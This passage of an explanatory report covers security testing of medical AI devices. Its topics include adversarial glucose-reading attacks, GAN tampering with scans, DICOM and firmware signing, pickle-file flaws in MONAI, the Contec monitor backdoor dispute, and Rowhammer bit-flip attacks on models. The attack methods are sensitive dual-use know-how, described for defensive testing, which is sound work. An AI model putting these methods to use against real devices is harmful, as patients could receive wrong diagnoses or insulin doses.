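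The researchers altered the readings with the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), which works on many kinds of data, not just images. URET starts with a genuine input and a list of permitted changes, such as raising or replacing a glucose value. It tries combinations of these changes and keeps the ones that push the prediction furthest towards the attacker's goal. The researchers allowed it to change only the monitor's readings. Each altered value had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The lower limits are the levels above which glucose counts as high while fasting and two hours after a meal.

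An attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal or low. The success rates varied widely between patients:

| True glucose | Attack scenario | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting, above 125 | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal, above 180 | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting, above 125 | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal, above 180 | 28.0% | 100% |

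Before the attack, the seven models had an average prediction error of about 18.3 mg/dL, and the worst had an error of about 21. The attack increased every model's error, and increased it more when the altered values had to exceed 180.

Attacks could succeed this often even against a well-made model. Glucose usually changes gradually, so a good model that receives a reading of 200 should predict a high level half an hour later. A model that ignored the reading would be dangerous for patients whose glucose really was 200. A useful control would be to replace the readings with a constant 200, without any search, and count how often the model predicts high glucose. If this worked nearly as well as URET, protecting the link between monitor and app would matter much more than changing the model.

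URET ranks possible changes by their effect on the model's loss, so a real attacker would probably need to see the model's predictions or build a similar model, even though the researchers call their attack black-box. An attacker who crudely sent a constant false reading would not need to do either.

The researchers suggest that some patients were harder to attack because a richer history had produced a more robust model. With only six patients, this is only a hypothesis, but the differences between patients are still a good reason to report results for each one.

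### Why false readings must look possible

The false glucose levels went no higher than 499, the highest level in the dataset, so each was one that a real patient could have. An app can easily reject a level of 5,000, and a patient would probably notice it, so a test with such values would reveal little about an attacker who wanted to avoid detection.

A glucose value that is plausible on its own can be implausible for a particular patient at a particular moment. For example, a rise from 90 to 210 mg/dL between readings five minutes apart is 24 mg/dL a minute, many times faster than a meal would normally cause. The experiment limited individual values but not how fast they changed, so some of the altered series may have contained jumps that a simple check would catch. A stricter test would also limit the change from one reading to the next.

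A sharp rise in glucose is plausible 40 minutes after a meal but looks odd at four in the morning. The patient's phone stores meal times, so testers should run the attack twice, with and without access to the phone's data, to measure how much protecting the phone would help.

### Detectors that learn from selected patients

One defence is to put an anomaly detector in front of the model. Like the programs that check for unsuitable scans, it flags readings that don't resemble its training data, so that the patient can measure again. Detecting false readings is difficult in diabetes because many real readings are abnormal. If a patient often has high glucose, a false high reading looks much like a real one.

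Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, proposed training the detector only on patients who are hard to attack. They first ran the URET attack on 12 people from OhioT1DM, then calculated a risk score for each moment:

R = S × (prediction without attack − prediction under attack)²

S represents how dangerous the mistake is. It is 64 if the model predicts high glucose for a patient whose level is low, and 32 if the level is normal. If an attack moves the prediction from 90 to 210, the score is 32 × 120² = 460,800. An error of the same size from a low level scores twice as much. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, without specialists, and list this as a weakness.

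The researchers grouped the 12 patients by how their scores changed over time and found that three were less vulnerable. Two of the three had the highest proportions of normal readings in the dataset. They trained three types of detector on data from the three less vulnerable patients and compared them with detectors trained on data from all 12. They measured recall, the share of false readings that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged readings that are false.

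For a detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data (kNN), recall rose by 27.5% and precision fell by 5%. For a detector that draws a boundary around normal data (One-Class SVM), recall rose by 16.8% and precision rose by 7.5%. These are relative changes, so a 27.5% rise from a recall of 0.60 would give about 0.77. The third detector, a neural network called MAD-GAN, detected every false reading whether it was trained on data from three patients or 12.

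The follow-up, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), adds two large sets of hospital records. The models for these records predict death and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the attacks alter pacemaker rates or heart rates. *ROAST* also includes attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients in the detector's training data. Without them, the detector might learn too narrow a range of normal readings and raise more false alarms. *ROAST* replaces the earlier hand-picked danger numbers with weights calculated from the data, but these weights measure statistical association, not medical severity.

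Compared with training on normal data from every patient, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% against URET and 3.93% against FGSM. The URET average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector and depends heavily on one, in which recall rose by 89.8%. If 16.2% is a simple average, recall in the other eight rose by an average of only about 7%. Against PGD, average recall across a wider set of detectors was slightly lower with ROAST (0.62) than with training on normal and attacked data from every patient (0.65).

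When the detector was trained without data from the more vulnerable patients, its average recall for that group rose from 0.65 to 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 for the less vulnerable group. But recall only accounts for missed attacks. Someone whose glucose is often high might get more false alarms from a detector trained on people with steadier levels, so testers should report precision for each group too.

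False alarms could make these detectors unusable. The ROAST training data were half normal and half attacked, so Elnawawy and colleagues set most of their detectors to treat about half of the training data as suspicious. They kept this setting for detectors trained only on normal data. Such a detector would flag about half of all ordinary readings, or 144 of the 288 that a monitor takes in a day. ROAST also cut the nearest-neighbour detector's precision from 0.60 to 0.39 under FGSM, so most of its warnings were false. The published figures compare ways of training a detector and don't estimate how well one would work for a patient at home.

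ROAST cut the time to train a detector by 88.3% on average, not counting the attack simulation that has to run first. For the glucose data, the simulation took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. Training MAD-GAN then took seven minutes instead of 29. A manufacturer would have to retrain that detector about 14 times to save any time overall.

In all these tests, the attacker didn't know the detector existed. The researchers leave an adaptive test to future work, so the recall figures are best treated as upper limits.

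### Why prediction error doesn't measure harm

The glucose researchers measured prediction error as the root mean square error. If p is the predicted glucose, g the actual level and n the number of predictions, then

RMSE = √[((p₁ − g₁)² + … + (pₙ − gₙ)²) ÷ n]

A model that is wrong by 18 mg/dL on each of 100 predictions has the same RMSE, 18 mg/dL, as a model that is right 99 times and wrong by 180 once. If that single error turns a low glucose level of 70 into a prediction of 250, the second model could cause an insulin overdose, while the first would rarely do much harm. RMSE also treats predictions that are too high and too low alike, although too much insulin can kill within hours and too little usually takes days.

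The harm also depends on how the dosing software uses the prediction. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 110, the target is 100 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. An attacker adds 100 to every reading for half an hour, so the software receives a value of about 210 six times. To correct the first one, it recommends (210 − 100) ÷ 50 = 2.2 units, which is already dangerous for this patient. It will then add almost nothing if it subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses, but otherwise it could recommend 2.2 units six times, or about 13 units in total.

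Recorded data can't reveal this difference. OhioT1DM contains the glucose levels that followed the insulin people actually took, so if an attacked system recommends ten extra units, the next recorded level stays the same. Testers need a closed-loop simulation, in which each dose affects the next reading:

1. They choose virtual patients, which are sets of equations for how a person's glucose responds to food and insulin. The set should include children and adults with different needs.
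2. The simulator calculates a patient's true glucose and produces a sensor reading from it, with ordinary measurement error.
3. The testers alter the reading, or whichever other part of the system they want to attack, and pass it to the dosing software.
4. The virtual patient receives the dose, the true glucose changes, and the cycle starts again with the next reading.
5. The testers repeat the run with the same meals but no attack, and compare the two.

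The main results are the lowest glucose level, the time spent below 70 mg/dL and the time in range (70 to 180 mg/dL). The American Diabetes Association recommends spending at least 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it. Unlike RMSE, these figures describe what happens to a patient, although a simulated patient can't notice symptoms of low glucose and eat sugar to correct it.

### Limiting the dose

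Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, used a closed-loop simulation to test a different defence. Their insulin delivery system limits how much insulin an untrusted model can deliver, rather than trying to recognise an attack.

The limit relies on the idea that all correct dosing methods should deliver the same total insulin over a long enough period, because food determines how much a patient needs, and should differ mainly in timing. GlucOS therefore runs two models every five minutes. One is a neural network that predicts future glucose and can dose early, and the other is a simple formula that responds only to current measurements. The system calculates how much more insulin the network has recommended than the formula over the past three hours. The network controls the pump until this difference reaches three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person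 needs even without eating. After that, GlucOS reduces the network's doses. For someone who needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, the difference could be at most 2.4 units.

Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. With the normal network, the patients' glucose was in range an average of 88.44% of the time. When the researchers multiplied every dose by ten, time in range fell to 0% because the patients' glucose was always low, which would have killed real people. With the limit in place, the same tenfold overdosing left them in range 78.22% of the time.

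That is a large improvement, and it meets the 70% recommendation. But the average doesn't show how much of the remaining 22% was below range, which matters most after an overdose. The researchers also focused on extreme attacks. A malicious model that stayed just within the limit and delivered its extra insulin at a bad time, such as before exercise, would be a harder test.

When the network worked properly, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 93.5% to 92.9% for adults and from 86.6% to 85.4% for children. The drop for adolescents, from 85.2% to 82.4%, removed most of the network's advantage over the simple formula, which achieved 82.0%.

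The researchers also tested the pump's driver, the software that turns a dose into commands for the pump. They attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and changed the driver so that it added, dropped or altered commands. A separate check compared each command with the dose the system had ordered and caught every change. The check raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

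GlucOS would not stop the Bluetooth attack, however. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are genuine, and both of their models use them. If a false reading of 240 arrives, the simple formula also increases insulin, so the network's dosing barely exceeds the formula's and the limit doesn't apply. Another check stops insulin delivery if glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, but a series of false high readings would hide the fall. GlucOS can also warn patients about 15 minutes before their glucose is likely to become low. That warning uses the same readings, so false high ones would prevent it.

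The detectors and the dose limit therefore cover different threats, and a system could use both. To protect against altered readings more directly, the monitor can attach a code to each one, calculated with a secret key from the value, the time and a running number. The app can then detect any change. Testers can check this by altering one digit, resending an old reading and sending a reading from a different monitor, and the app should reject all three. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a review which found that many monitors send glucose values over Bluetooth without encryption, so testers cannot assume that a monitor has this basic protection. The code would still fail if the attacker controlled the monitor's software, because the monitor would then attach a valid code to a false value.

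### Adding and removing tumours

Scans can contain false data too. In 2019, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues published *CT-GAN*, a method that adds lung cancers to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. CT-GAN replaces only a small block of the three-dimensional scan and leaves the rest unchanged.

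Three radiologists who didn't know that researchers had altered the scans diagnosed cancer in almost every scan with an added tumour, and cleared nearly all the patients whose tumours had been erased from the images. They still misread most of the altered scans after learning of the attack. A lung cancer screening software program did no better.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues ran a similar test with mammograms from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. They trained a program to detect breast cancer, then used GANs to remove cancers from images that had them and insert cancers into images that didn't. Among images the program had read correctly before the alterations, it classified 42 of 44 with cancers removed as healthy (95.5%) and reported cancer in 209 of 319 with cancers inserted (65.5%). Overall, the alterations changed its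 diagnosis in 251 of 363 cases (69.1%).

If an attacker removes every visible sign of a cancer from an image, a program that reports no cancer has read the image correctly, whereas a program fooled by tiny pixel changes has misread it. Zhou and colleagues also scored the program on whether it matched what the altered images appeared to show. It read the false images more reliably than the genuine ones, with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the real diagnoses on the original images. A more accurate program might be fooled even more often, so the manufacturer can't fix this problem by improving the model.

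### Whether radiologists notice

Zhou and colleagues then showed five breast imaging specialists 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and asked which were real. Afterwards, the specialists studied 100 pairs of original and altered images, with the differences displayed beside them, and took a second test with 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
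|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The figures give only weak support to the researchers' view that training is promising. On average, the readers spotted 46% of the altered images before training and 49% afterwards, while their recognition of real images fell from 83% to 78%. Two readers clearly improved at spotting altered images and one got much worse. In an earlier session with only real images, three of the five readers rejected or were unsure about at least 40% of them, so suspicion alone can lead a radiologist to doubt genuine scans.

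Unlike in clinical work, the readers had no medical history or earlier scans to compare, which made the test harder. The images also had a lower resolution than normal mammograms. Two of the readers repeated the test at an even lower resolution and generally found the false images easier to judge, so realistic full-size forgeries might be harder to spot.

Newer tools can create an entire X-ray from a written description. According to *Alarming New Study* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays. Half were made by AI, some with ChatGPT and others with RoentGen, a model for chest X-rays. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterward whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images.

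Once told that some of the X-rays were synthetic, the radiologists classified an average of 75% correctly. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% for the ChatGPT set and from 62% to 78% for the RoentGen set. As in the mammography study, years of experience made no difference. Four general AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the ChatGPT set and between 52% and 89% on the RoentGen set, so a hospital couldn't rely on one of them alone to detect synthetic X-rays.

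Accuracy of 75% would be of little use in a clinic, where forgeries are presumably very rare. If one X-ray in 10,000 were false and radiologists wrongly doubted a quarter of the genuine ones, they would question about 2,500 real images for a good chance of catching the forgery. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Generated X-Rays Are So Real, Even Radiologists Can’t Tell the Difference* lists some warning signs, including overly smooth bones, very symmetrical lungs and unnaturally neat fractures. Image generators may stop making these mistakes, so training based on them could soon be out of date.

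The 2026 study tested wholly synthetic X-rays, which are a different threat from an altered scan of a real patient. A radiologist who compares a synthetic chest X-ray with the patient's previous one may notice that the ribs don't match. The ribs would match in a scan altered with CT-GAN, because the scan is of the real patient. Few other studies can show how convincing generated images are. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies that generated medical images, mostly to train other programs, and found that only 50 included any assessment by human readers.

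### How a false scan gets into the archive

Hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which receives them from the scanners and sends copies to radiologists' screens and AI programs. The files use a standard format called DICOM, which combines the image with details such as the patient's name, identity number and scan date. The format makes it easy to connect equipment from different companies, but it also lets anyone with network access read and alter an unprotected file using widely available software.

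The DICOM standard includes encryption and digital signatures, but hospitals don't have to use them. In a basic DICOM connection, each machine gives its own name to identify itself. An archive that accepts this name without further proof may store a scan from an attacker's computer as if it came from the CT scanner.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky's team connected a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network and captured scans that the scanner sent without encryption. This is much stronger evidence of a practical problem than an assumed break-in, although it comes from a single hospital.

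An attacker could also alter a scan before it leaves the scanner or after it reaches the archive. Elnawawy and colleagues list published weaknesses in X-ray machines and other scanners. They also note that the maker of Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in tissue samples, encrypts the connection between the program and its servers. Encryption protects the image while it travels over that connection but can't detect earlier changes.

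### Checking encryption, signatures and origin

Encryption prevents an outsider from reading or changing a scan as it travels between two machines. A digital signature reveals any change made after the scanner signs the file, wherever it happens. The scanner calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a private key, and any program with the matching public key can check it. A provenance record shows which machine made the scan and what each program has done to it since.

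Testers can check all three in a laboratory copy of the hospital's system:

| What the testers do | What should happen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record the traffic between scanner, archive and AI program | They can't read any image or patient details | Someone alters the scan on one of the machines |
| Connect an unknown computer, or one with an expired certificate | The archive refuses the connection | An attacker takes over an approved computer |
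| Change one pixel in a signed scan | The AI program rejects the scan | Someone alters the scan before the scanner signs it |
| Put one patient's signed scan in another patient's record | The program rejects it | The signature covers only the image and not the patient's identity |
| Remove the signature | The program treats the scan as unverified | The program accepts unsigned files from older scanners |
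| Send last year's genuine scan as today's | The program notices the old date or a duplicate | The program checks only that the signature is valid |

The testers should run these checks on the AI program as well as the archive. If only the archive verifies signatures, someone could alter an image on its way to the program without being detected. The test also has to include the radiologist's screen, because a warning won't prevent a wrong diagnosis if it appears only in a log file that nobody reads.

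Routine hospital work can also invalidate a scan's digital signature, because compressing an old scan, correcting a misspelt name or removing personal details before sharing a file changes the data. The program that makes the change can add its own signature and record what it did. Testers should therefore send a large batch of legitimately processed scans through the system and count how many it rejects.

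The 2026 X-ray study recommends invisible watermarks, according to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. A watermark hides a mark of ownership in the image itself, so, unlike a separate signature, it can remain if someone copies the picture into a new file. The scanner has to add the watermark when it makes a genuine scan, because criminals who create false scans are unlikely to label them. A watermark also changes the pixels slightly, so the manufacturer would need to retest the diagnostic program on watermarked scans.

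## Tampering with device software, firmware and model files

Testers also check that the code and model running in a device are the ones the manufacturer released, because a signed scan offers little protection if someone has altered the program that reads it. The code includes firmware, the built-in software that starts the device and controls its hardware.

The main tool is the digital signature, which works as it does for scans. The manufacturer signs each file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, and the device checks it later. This reveals changes only in the files the signature covers, and only at the moment of the check, so testers follow the software from the manufacturer's computers to the device's memory:

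| Stage | What an attacker could change | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build system, which turns source code into a finished program | The source code or the finished program | Code review; two separate builds that must match | Rebuild the release on a clean computer and compare hashes |
| Third-party libraries | A library the manufacturer downloads | A fixed list of versions and hashes | Offer an altered library under the right name and see if the build stops |
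| Model file | The weights, or code hidden in the file | A signature; a format that holds only data | Change one weight and try to load the file |
| Update package | The contents or version | A signature and a version check | Send an altered package, one signed with the wrong key, and a genuine but outdated one |
| Secure start-up, in which each program checks the next before running it | The firmware or operating system | A first check built into the chip | Change one byte at each step and restart the device |
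| Running memory | Weights or settings already loaded | Error-correcting memory; repeated checks | Flip bits in a laboratory copy and time the alarm |
| Logs | The record of a change | A copy on another computer | Make a known change, try to erase its entry and look for the copy |

Testers need to try installing an outdated package because its signature is still valid, and an attacker could use it to bring back a flaw that the manufacturer has fixed. They should also check whether the device verifies the model at start-up, because a device may verify its operating system and then load the model from unprotected storage.

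An attack on the build system is especially serious because the manufacturer may sign the altered software. Chase and colleagues warn that malware added during development would be in every device that receives the software. Comparing two builds would not reveal the malware if both came from the same altered source code. In July 2026, Philips told customers in its *Security Advisories* (2026) that someone had gained access to part of the source code of the cybersecurity company Trellix. Trellix found no immediate sign that anyone had exploited the code, and Philips knew of no effect on its own products.

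### Ordinary software tests and learned weights

A static analysis tool checks code, without running it, for dangerous patterns such as a password written into the program. Chase and colleagues point out that AI-written code could contain unusual bugs that tools built around established patterns may miss. Static analysis also reveals little about a model's behaviour, because the tool treats the model's weights as data. A program that grades retinal photographs runs the same multiplications and additions whether its weights are good or bad.

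Fuzzing means sending a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find crashes. For an imaging device, these might be files that end too early or give the wrong image size. Many fuzzing tools keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. This works well for the software that opens a scan, but less well for a neural network, where nearly every valid image goes through the same code. A missed tumour also doesn't cause a crash, so the tool would record it as a normal run.

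A vulnerability scanner compares a device's software versions and network services with a database of known flaws. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and the database is unlikely to have an entry for a model that misses small haemorrhages.

US law requires connected devices to have a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions. In July 2026, Philips was following an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on DCMTK, a library that many medical imaging programs use to handle DICOM files. A hospital with complete lists could quickly find which of its products contain the library, though it would still have to ask whether each one uses the faulty part.

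Testers check the list against the files in the finished device. For a device that runs partly in the cloud, Chase and colleagues say the list should include the virtual machines, the cloud services and every layer of the software packages that run there. Testers can't tell from a model's name and version whether someone has altered its weights, so a useful entry would also give the model's hash and the version of its training data.

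Penetration testers can combine several small flaws into a route to the model file. Replacing the file proves that an attacker could reach it, but doesn't show how a subtly altered model would affect patients. To measure those effects, another team has to run the altered model on medical cases with known answers. Mitra and colleagues write that security assessments often overlook weaknesses in the model and the ways an attacker could exploit them through connected devices.

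### Model files that run code

Developers often save models with pickle, a Python format that can store instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add their own instructions to the file, which run as soon as someone loads it.

MONAI, a free toolkit for medical imaging AI, had this problem. One part of MONAI loaded model files with a setting that accepts only weights, but other parts did not, according to *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source flaws. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58756* notes that imaging systems often have access to patient data and internal networks, which makes such an attack more damaging. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) describes a second flaw, in which MONAI automatically unpacked pickle data from certain entries. Both flaws affected versions up to 1.5.0 and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

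The tracking site vuln.today's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) recorded public attack code for the first flaw in September 2025 and a patch in March 2026, though the patch may have come out earlier. Static analysis is good at finding this kind of mistake because a tool can list every place where a program loads a model. Testers can then give the device a model file with a harmless added instruction, such as one that creates an empty file, and check that the device doesn't run the instruction.

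Attackers have also exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a related tool for labelling medical images for training. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reports that the flaw let anyone who could reach the server write files to it without logging in, and that CISA lists it in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. MONAI Label isn't a medical device, but an attacker who can write files to its server might be able to alter training images or models before the manufacturer signs anything.

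Some newer formats, such as safetensors, store only numbers and descriptions of them. They remove the risk of hidden code, but an attacker can still change the numbers. A device can detect that change by checking the file's digital signature, unless the attacker has the signing key. A valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when it was signed.

Signatures may also weaken during a device's lifetime. Chase and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used signature methods and allow attackers to forge updates. Replacing the method may be difficult in an implant that doctors can reprogram only through a medical procedure. Testers should therefore check whether a device that will be used for decades can switch to a new signature method and then reject updates signed with the old one.

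### Changing the answer without changing the model

An attacker may not need to alter the model's weights. Suppose a program reads 100 head scans that show bleeding and gives 90 of them a score of at least 0.5, but only 40 a score of at least 0.9. If someone raises the alarm threshold in a settings file from 0.5 to 0.9, sensitivity falls from 90% to 40%. The model file is unchanged, so its hash stays the same, and every scan keeps its score, so the AUC stays the same too.

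Tampering with preprocessing settings can have similar effects. A wrong brightness range could hide bleeding before the image reaches the model, and swapping the red and blue channels of a retinal photograph would give the model colours that were not in its training data. The file that matches the model's output numbers to diagnoses is even easier to tamper with, because swapping "healthy" and "refer" in it reverses every result.

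The manufacturer should sign the model, thresholds, preprocessing code and list of diagnoses as one package. Hospitals sometimes have good reasons to adjust a threshold, so the device also needs a record of which values are permitted and who may change them. Testers can alter each setting in turn, first within the permitted range and then outside it, and check whether the device accepts the change and logs it.

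They should also run a few stored images through the whole device and compare the results with those recorded at release. This can reveal a changed setting that the signature doesn't cover. The images need scores close to the threshold, because a scan with a score of 0.99 would still trigger an alarm after the threshold rose to 0.9.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that tracks heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure and other vital signs. On 30 January 2025, CISA published the fact sheet *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025). Here, "backdoor" means a hidden way into the device's ordinary firmware, not a hidden behaviour in a model.

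CISA was checking whether Contec had fixed a flaw that an outside researcher had reported. In the firmware, CISA's team found a function that connected to a fixed internet address and copied programs from there over the monitor's own. The function neither checked a signature nor recorded which files it replaced. The address belonged to a university, not a hospital or device manufacturer.

The team then built a simulated network, created a fake patient and attached sensors to the monitor. As soon as the monitor started, it began sending patient data to the same address.

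Contec sent CISA two pre-release fixes. The second removed a command that switched on the network port, but the copying function still switched the port on without it. CISA discovered this by examining the finished program. This is a good reason to retest the whole attack path after a fix instead of only checking that the manufacturer changed the faulty line.

The security company Claroty disputed the word "backdoor" in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*. Its researchers bought a monitor and read the firmware from its memory chip. They found that Contec's manual listed the address and told hospitals to assign it to their central monitoring computer. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor during start-up. It concluded that the design was most likely insecure but without malicious intent.

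The design was still dangerous because the monitor could look for updates on the public internet unless a hospital had set up its network as the manual described. In 2022, Claroty had shown that it could take control of a monitor by impersonating the update server, then display false vital signs or make the monitor unusable.

On 25 February 2025, CISA revised its advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, to explain that the function runs when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. CISA also added a separate flaw reported by Claroty, in which pressing a button during start-up triggers a similar download. CISA kept the term "backdoor", while a later analysis by Palo Alto Networks, *Healthcare Monitors at Risk Beyond a Backdoor*, referred to a "suspected backdoor".

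On the public evidence, Claroty's explanation is more likely. CISA emphasised the missing signature check, version tracking and log, but a careless programmer could also have left these out, and the manual gives an innocent reason for the strange address. Firmware tests can establish what a function allows an attacker to do, but they seldom show why someone wrote it. Someone at Contec could still have had another purpose in mind, and Claroty says that further intelligence could change its assessment.

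The dispute drew attention away from a flaw that CISA rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, compared with 7.5 for the disputed update function. Malformed network messages could write data into the wrong part of the monitor's memory and let an attacker run code. Fuzzing is designed to find this kind of mistake.

In July 2025, the FDA updated its notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), to announce a patch that removes all networking from the monitors, so staff now have to read them at the bedside. An older line in the notice still says that no patch exists, and so does a 2026 Fox News opinion piece, *Chinese spy tech is endangering US hospitals*. The FDA knew of no injuries or security incidents related to the flaws.

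### Flipping bits in a running model

A device can load a genuine, signed model and still run an altered one if something changes the weights in memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping some of their bits.

The effect depends heavily on which bits flip. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative, did not consistently reduce accuracy in many networks. But in an attack described in *BitFlipScope* (2025), 13 carefully chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image network, from 69.8% to 0.1%.

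The attackers behind that result used the model's gradients to choose which bits to flip. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) tested an attacker who had recovered only part of the stored model. With 80% recovered, 20 flips reduced the accuracy of a small network, MobileNetV2, from 69.84% to 8.1%. With 60% recovered, 100 flips reduced the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet50, from 75% to about 40%.

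Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, developed an attack that requires no weights at all. It exploits the way developers compress models. They store most weights as 8-bit integers but keep a few sensitive numbers in a longer format, often 32 bits. If each step in the stored integer is worth s, flipping bit k changes the value by

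change = s × 2ᵏ

If one step of an 8-bit weight is worth 0.01, flipping its highest bit (k = 7) changes the weight by 1.28. A 32-bit number may have steps of only 0.0001, but flipping bit 20 changes it by about 105. In image networks, many of these 32-bit numbers are biases, which the network adds to a whole set of intermediate results, so one error can spread across the image.

In tests on six compressed convolutional networks, five for images and one for spoken commands, flipping one random bit in a typical group of biases disturbed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much as flipping one in a typical group of 8-bit weights. Most random flips have little effect because they land in the 8-bit weights, which take up at least 90% of the model's memory. An attacker who knows only the model's structure can target the biases instead, where flipping almost any bit is enough to disturb the output.

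The researchers first simulated the attack, assuming they could flip bits in the chosen groups. The simulated attack reduced all ten test models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, usually with no more than 24 flips. They then attacked a real computer with current software and built-in protection against Rowhammer. In typical runs, the attack reduced four language models to guessing and cut ResNet50's accuracy from 96% to 21%.

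None of the ten models was medical. The attacker had to know the model's structure, run a program on the same computer and find memory cells that flip. Such an attack is more plausible on a shared server than in a sealed bedside device. Error-correcting memory helps, but *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it typically can't correct several flips at once.

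Bits can also flip by accident. To test for this, the 2021 safety paper chose fault locations at random. It tested 500 sets of faults in the stored weights on 1,000 images each, then 100,000 faults in the network's temporary results on one image each. Random tests like these estimate reliability, but good results don't rule out an attack on a few selected bits. Results from one chip may also not apply to another. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which studies faults caused by electromagnetic pulses, warns that fault rates from reprogrammable chips don't directly apply to the packaged AI chips in commercial products.

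Papers report the damage in different ways. *Maximal Brain Damage* divides the lost accuracy by the original accuracy:

accuracy reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

ResNet50's accuracy fell 75 percentage points, from 96% to 21%, which is a 78% reduction by this measure. Even a clearly defined accuracy score can hide a medical failure. Abumandour and colleagues define chance accuracy as the score from always giving the most common answer. If 95% of the people at a screening clinic are healthy, a ruined model that calls everyone healthy is still right 95% of the time, but it misses every sick person. Testers should measure sensitivity after each set of flips.

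Abumandour and colleagues also tried two defences. Limiting the range of values inside the network made no difference. A second model, which checked the first, flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the correct answers. The flags could still protect patients if the device stops giving results when they begin.

### Testing a model in someone else's cloud

Small wearable and implanted devices may lack the computing power for a large model, so the manufacturer runs it on another company's servers. Chase and colleagues point out that the manufacturer can test its own code but must follow the provider's rules of engagement when testing the provider's systems. Those rules might forbid attacks on the underlying computers or tests that overload the service. A bit-flip test on a shared server could corrupt another customer's data, so the manufacturer would have to run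 that test on its own hardware.

A penetration test report should therefore list which parts the testers attacked and which they relied on the provider's assurances for. Chase and colleagues note that cloud providers are not regulated and can introduce unknown risks. They suggest using the purchasing rules in ISO 13485, a quality standard for medical devices, to require suppliers to have contingency plans. A contract can't prove that a plan works, but the manufacturer can cut its own connection to the cloud, without the provider's permission, and see what the device does.

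### Models that keep learning

Each version of a locked model has one correct hash, so any difference is a reason to stop. An adaptive model changes its weights as it learns, so its hash would no longer match the original after the first legitimate update, and the device needs another way to distinguish learning from tampering.

Chase and colleagues warn that an adaptive system may also skip validation against a fixed test set. The new data it learns from may be malicious, or may include the model's own earlier results, which can gradually make the model worse.

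One solution is to let a copy of the model learn while the approved version stays in clinical use. The manufacturer tests the copy on the fixed set, signs it if it passes and keeps the old version in case of problems. It should compare each candidate with the original release as well as the latest version. If each update is allowed to lose half a percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could all pass and together reduce sensitivity from 95% to 90%.

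This slows learning, and the fixed set may no longer represent current patients. It also won't reveal a poisoned model that fails only when a hidden trigger is present. Testers can still check that the control exists by submitting a deliberately worse copy and confirming that the device keeps using the approved one.

### When the model is missing, altered or unreachable

A safe-failure test checks what a device does when its model can't give a trustworthy answer. The testers first need the manufacturer's definition of a safe state. For a program that looks for bleeding on head scans, this could mean marking a scan "not analysed" and leaving it in the radiologist's normal queue. An insulin system might return to a preset background dose and alert the patient to take over, because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin.

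The testers run the device normally, then introduce one fault at a time:

| Fault | Safe response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| The model file is missing | The device reports that it can't analyse scans | It shows no marks, as it would for a healthy patient |
| Someone has altered one weight | It rejects the file and loads the last approved version | It uses the altered file and writes a warning only in a log |
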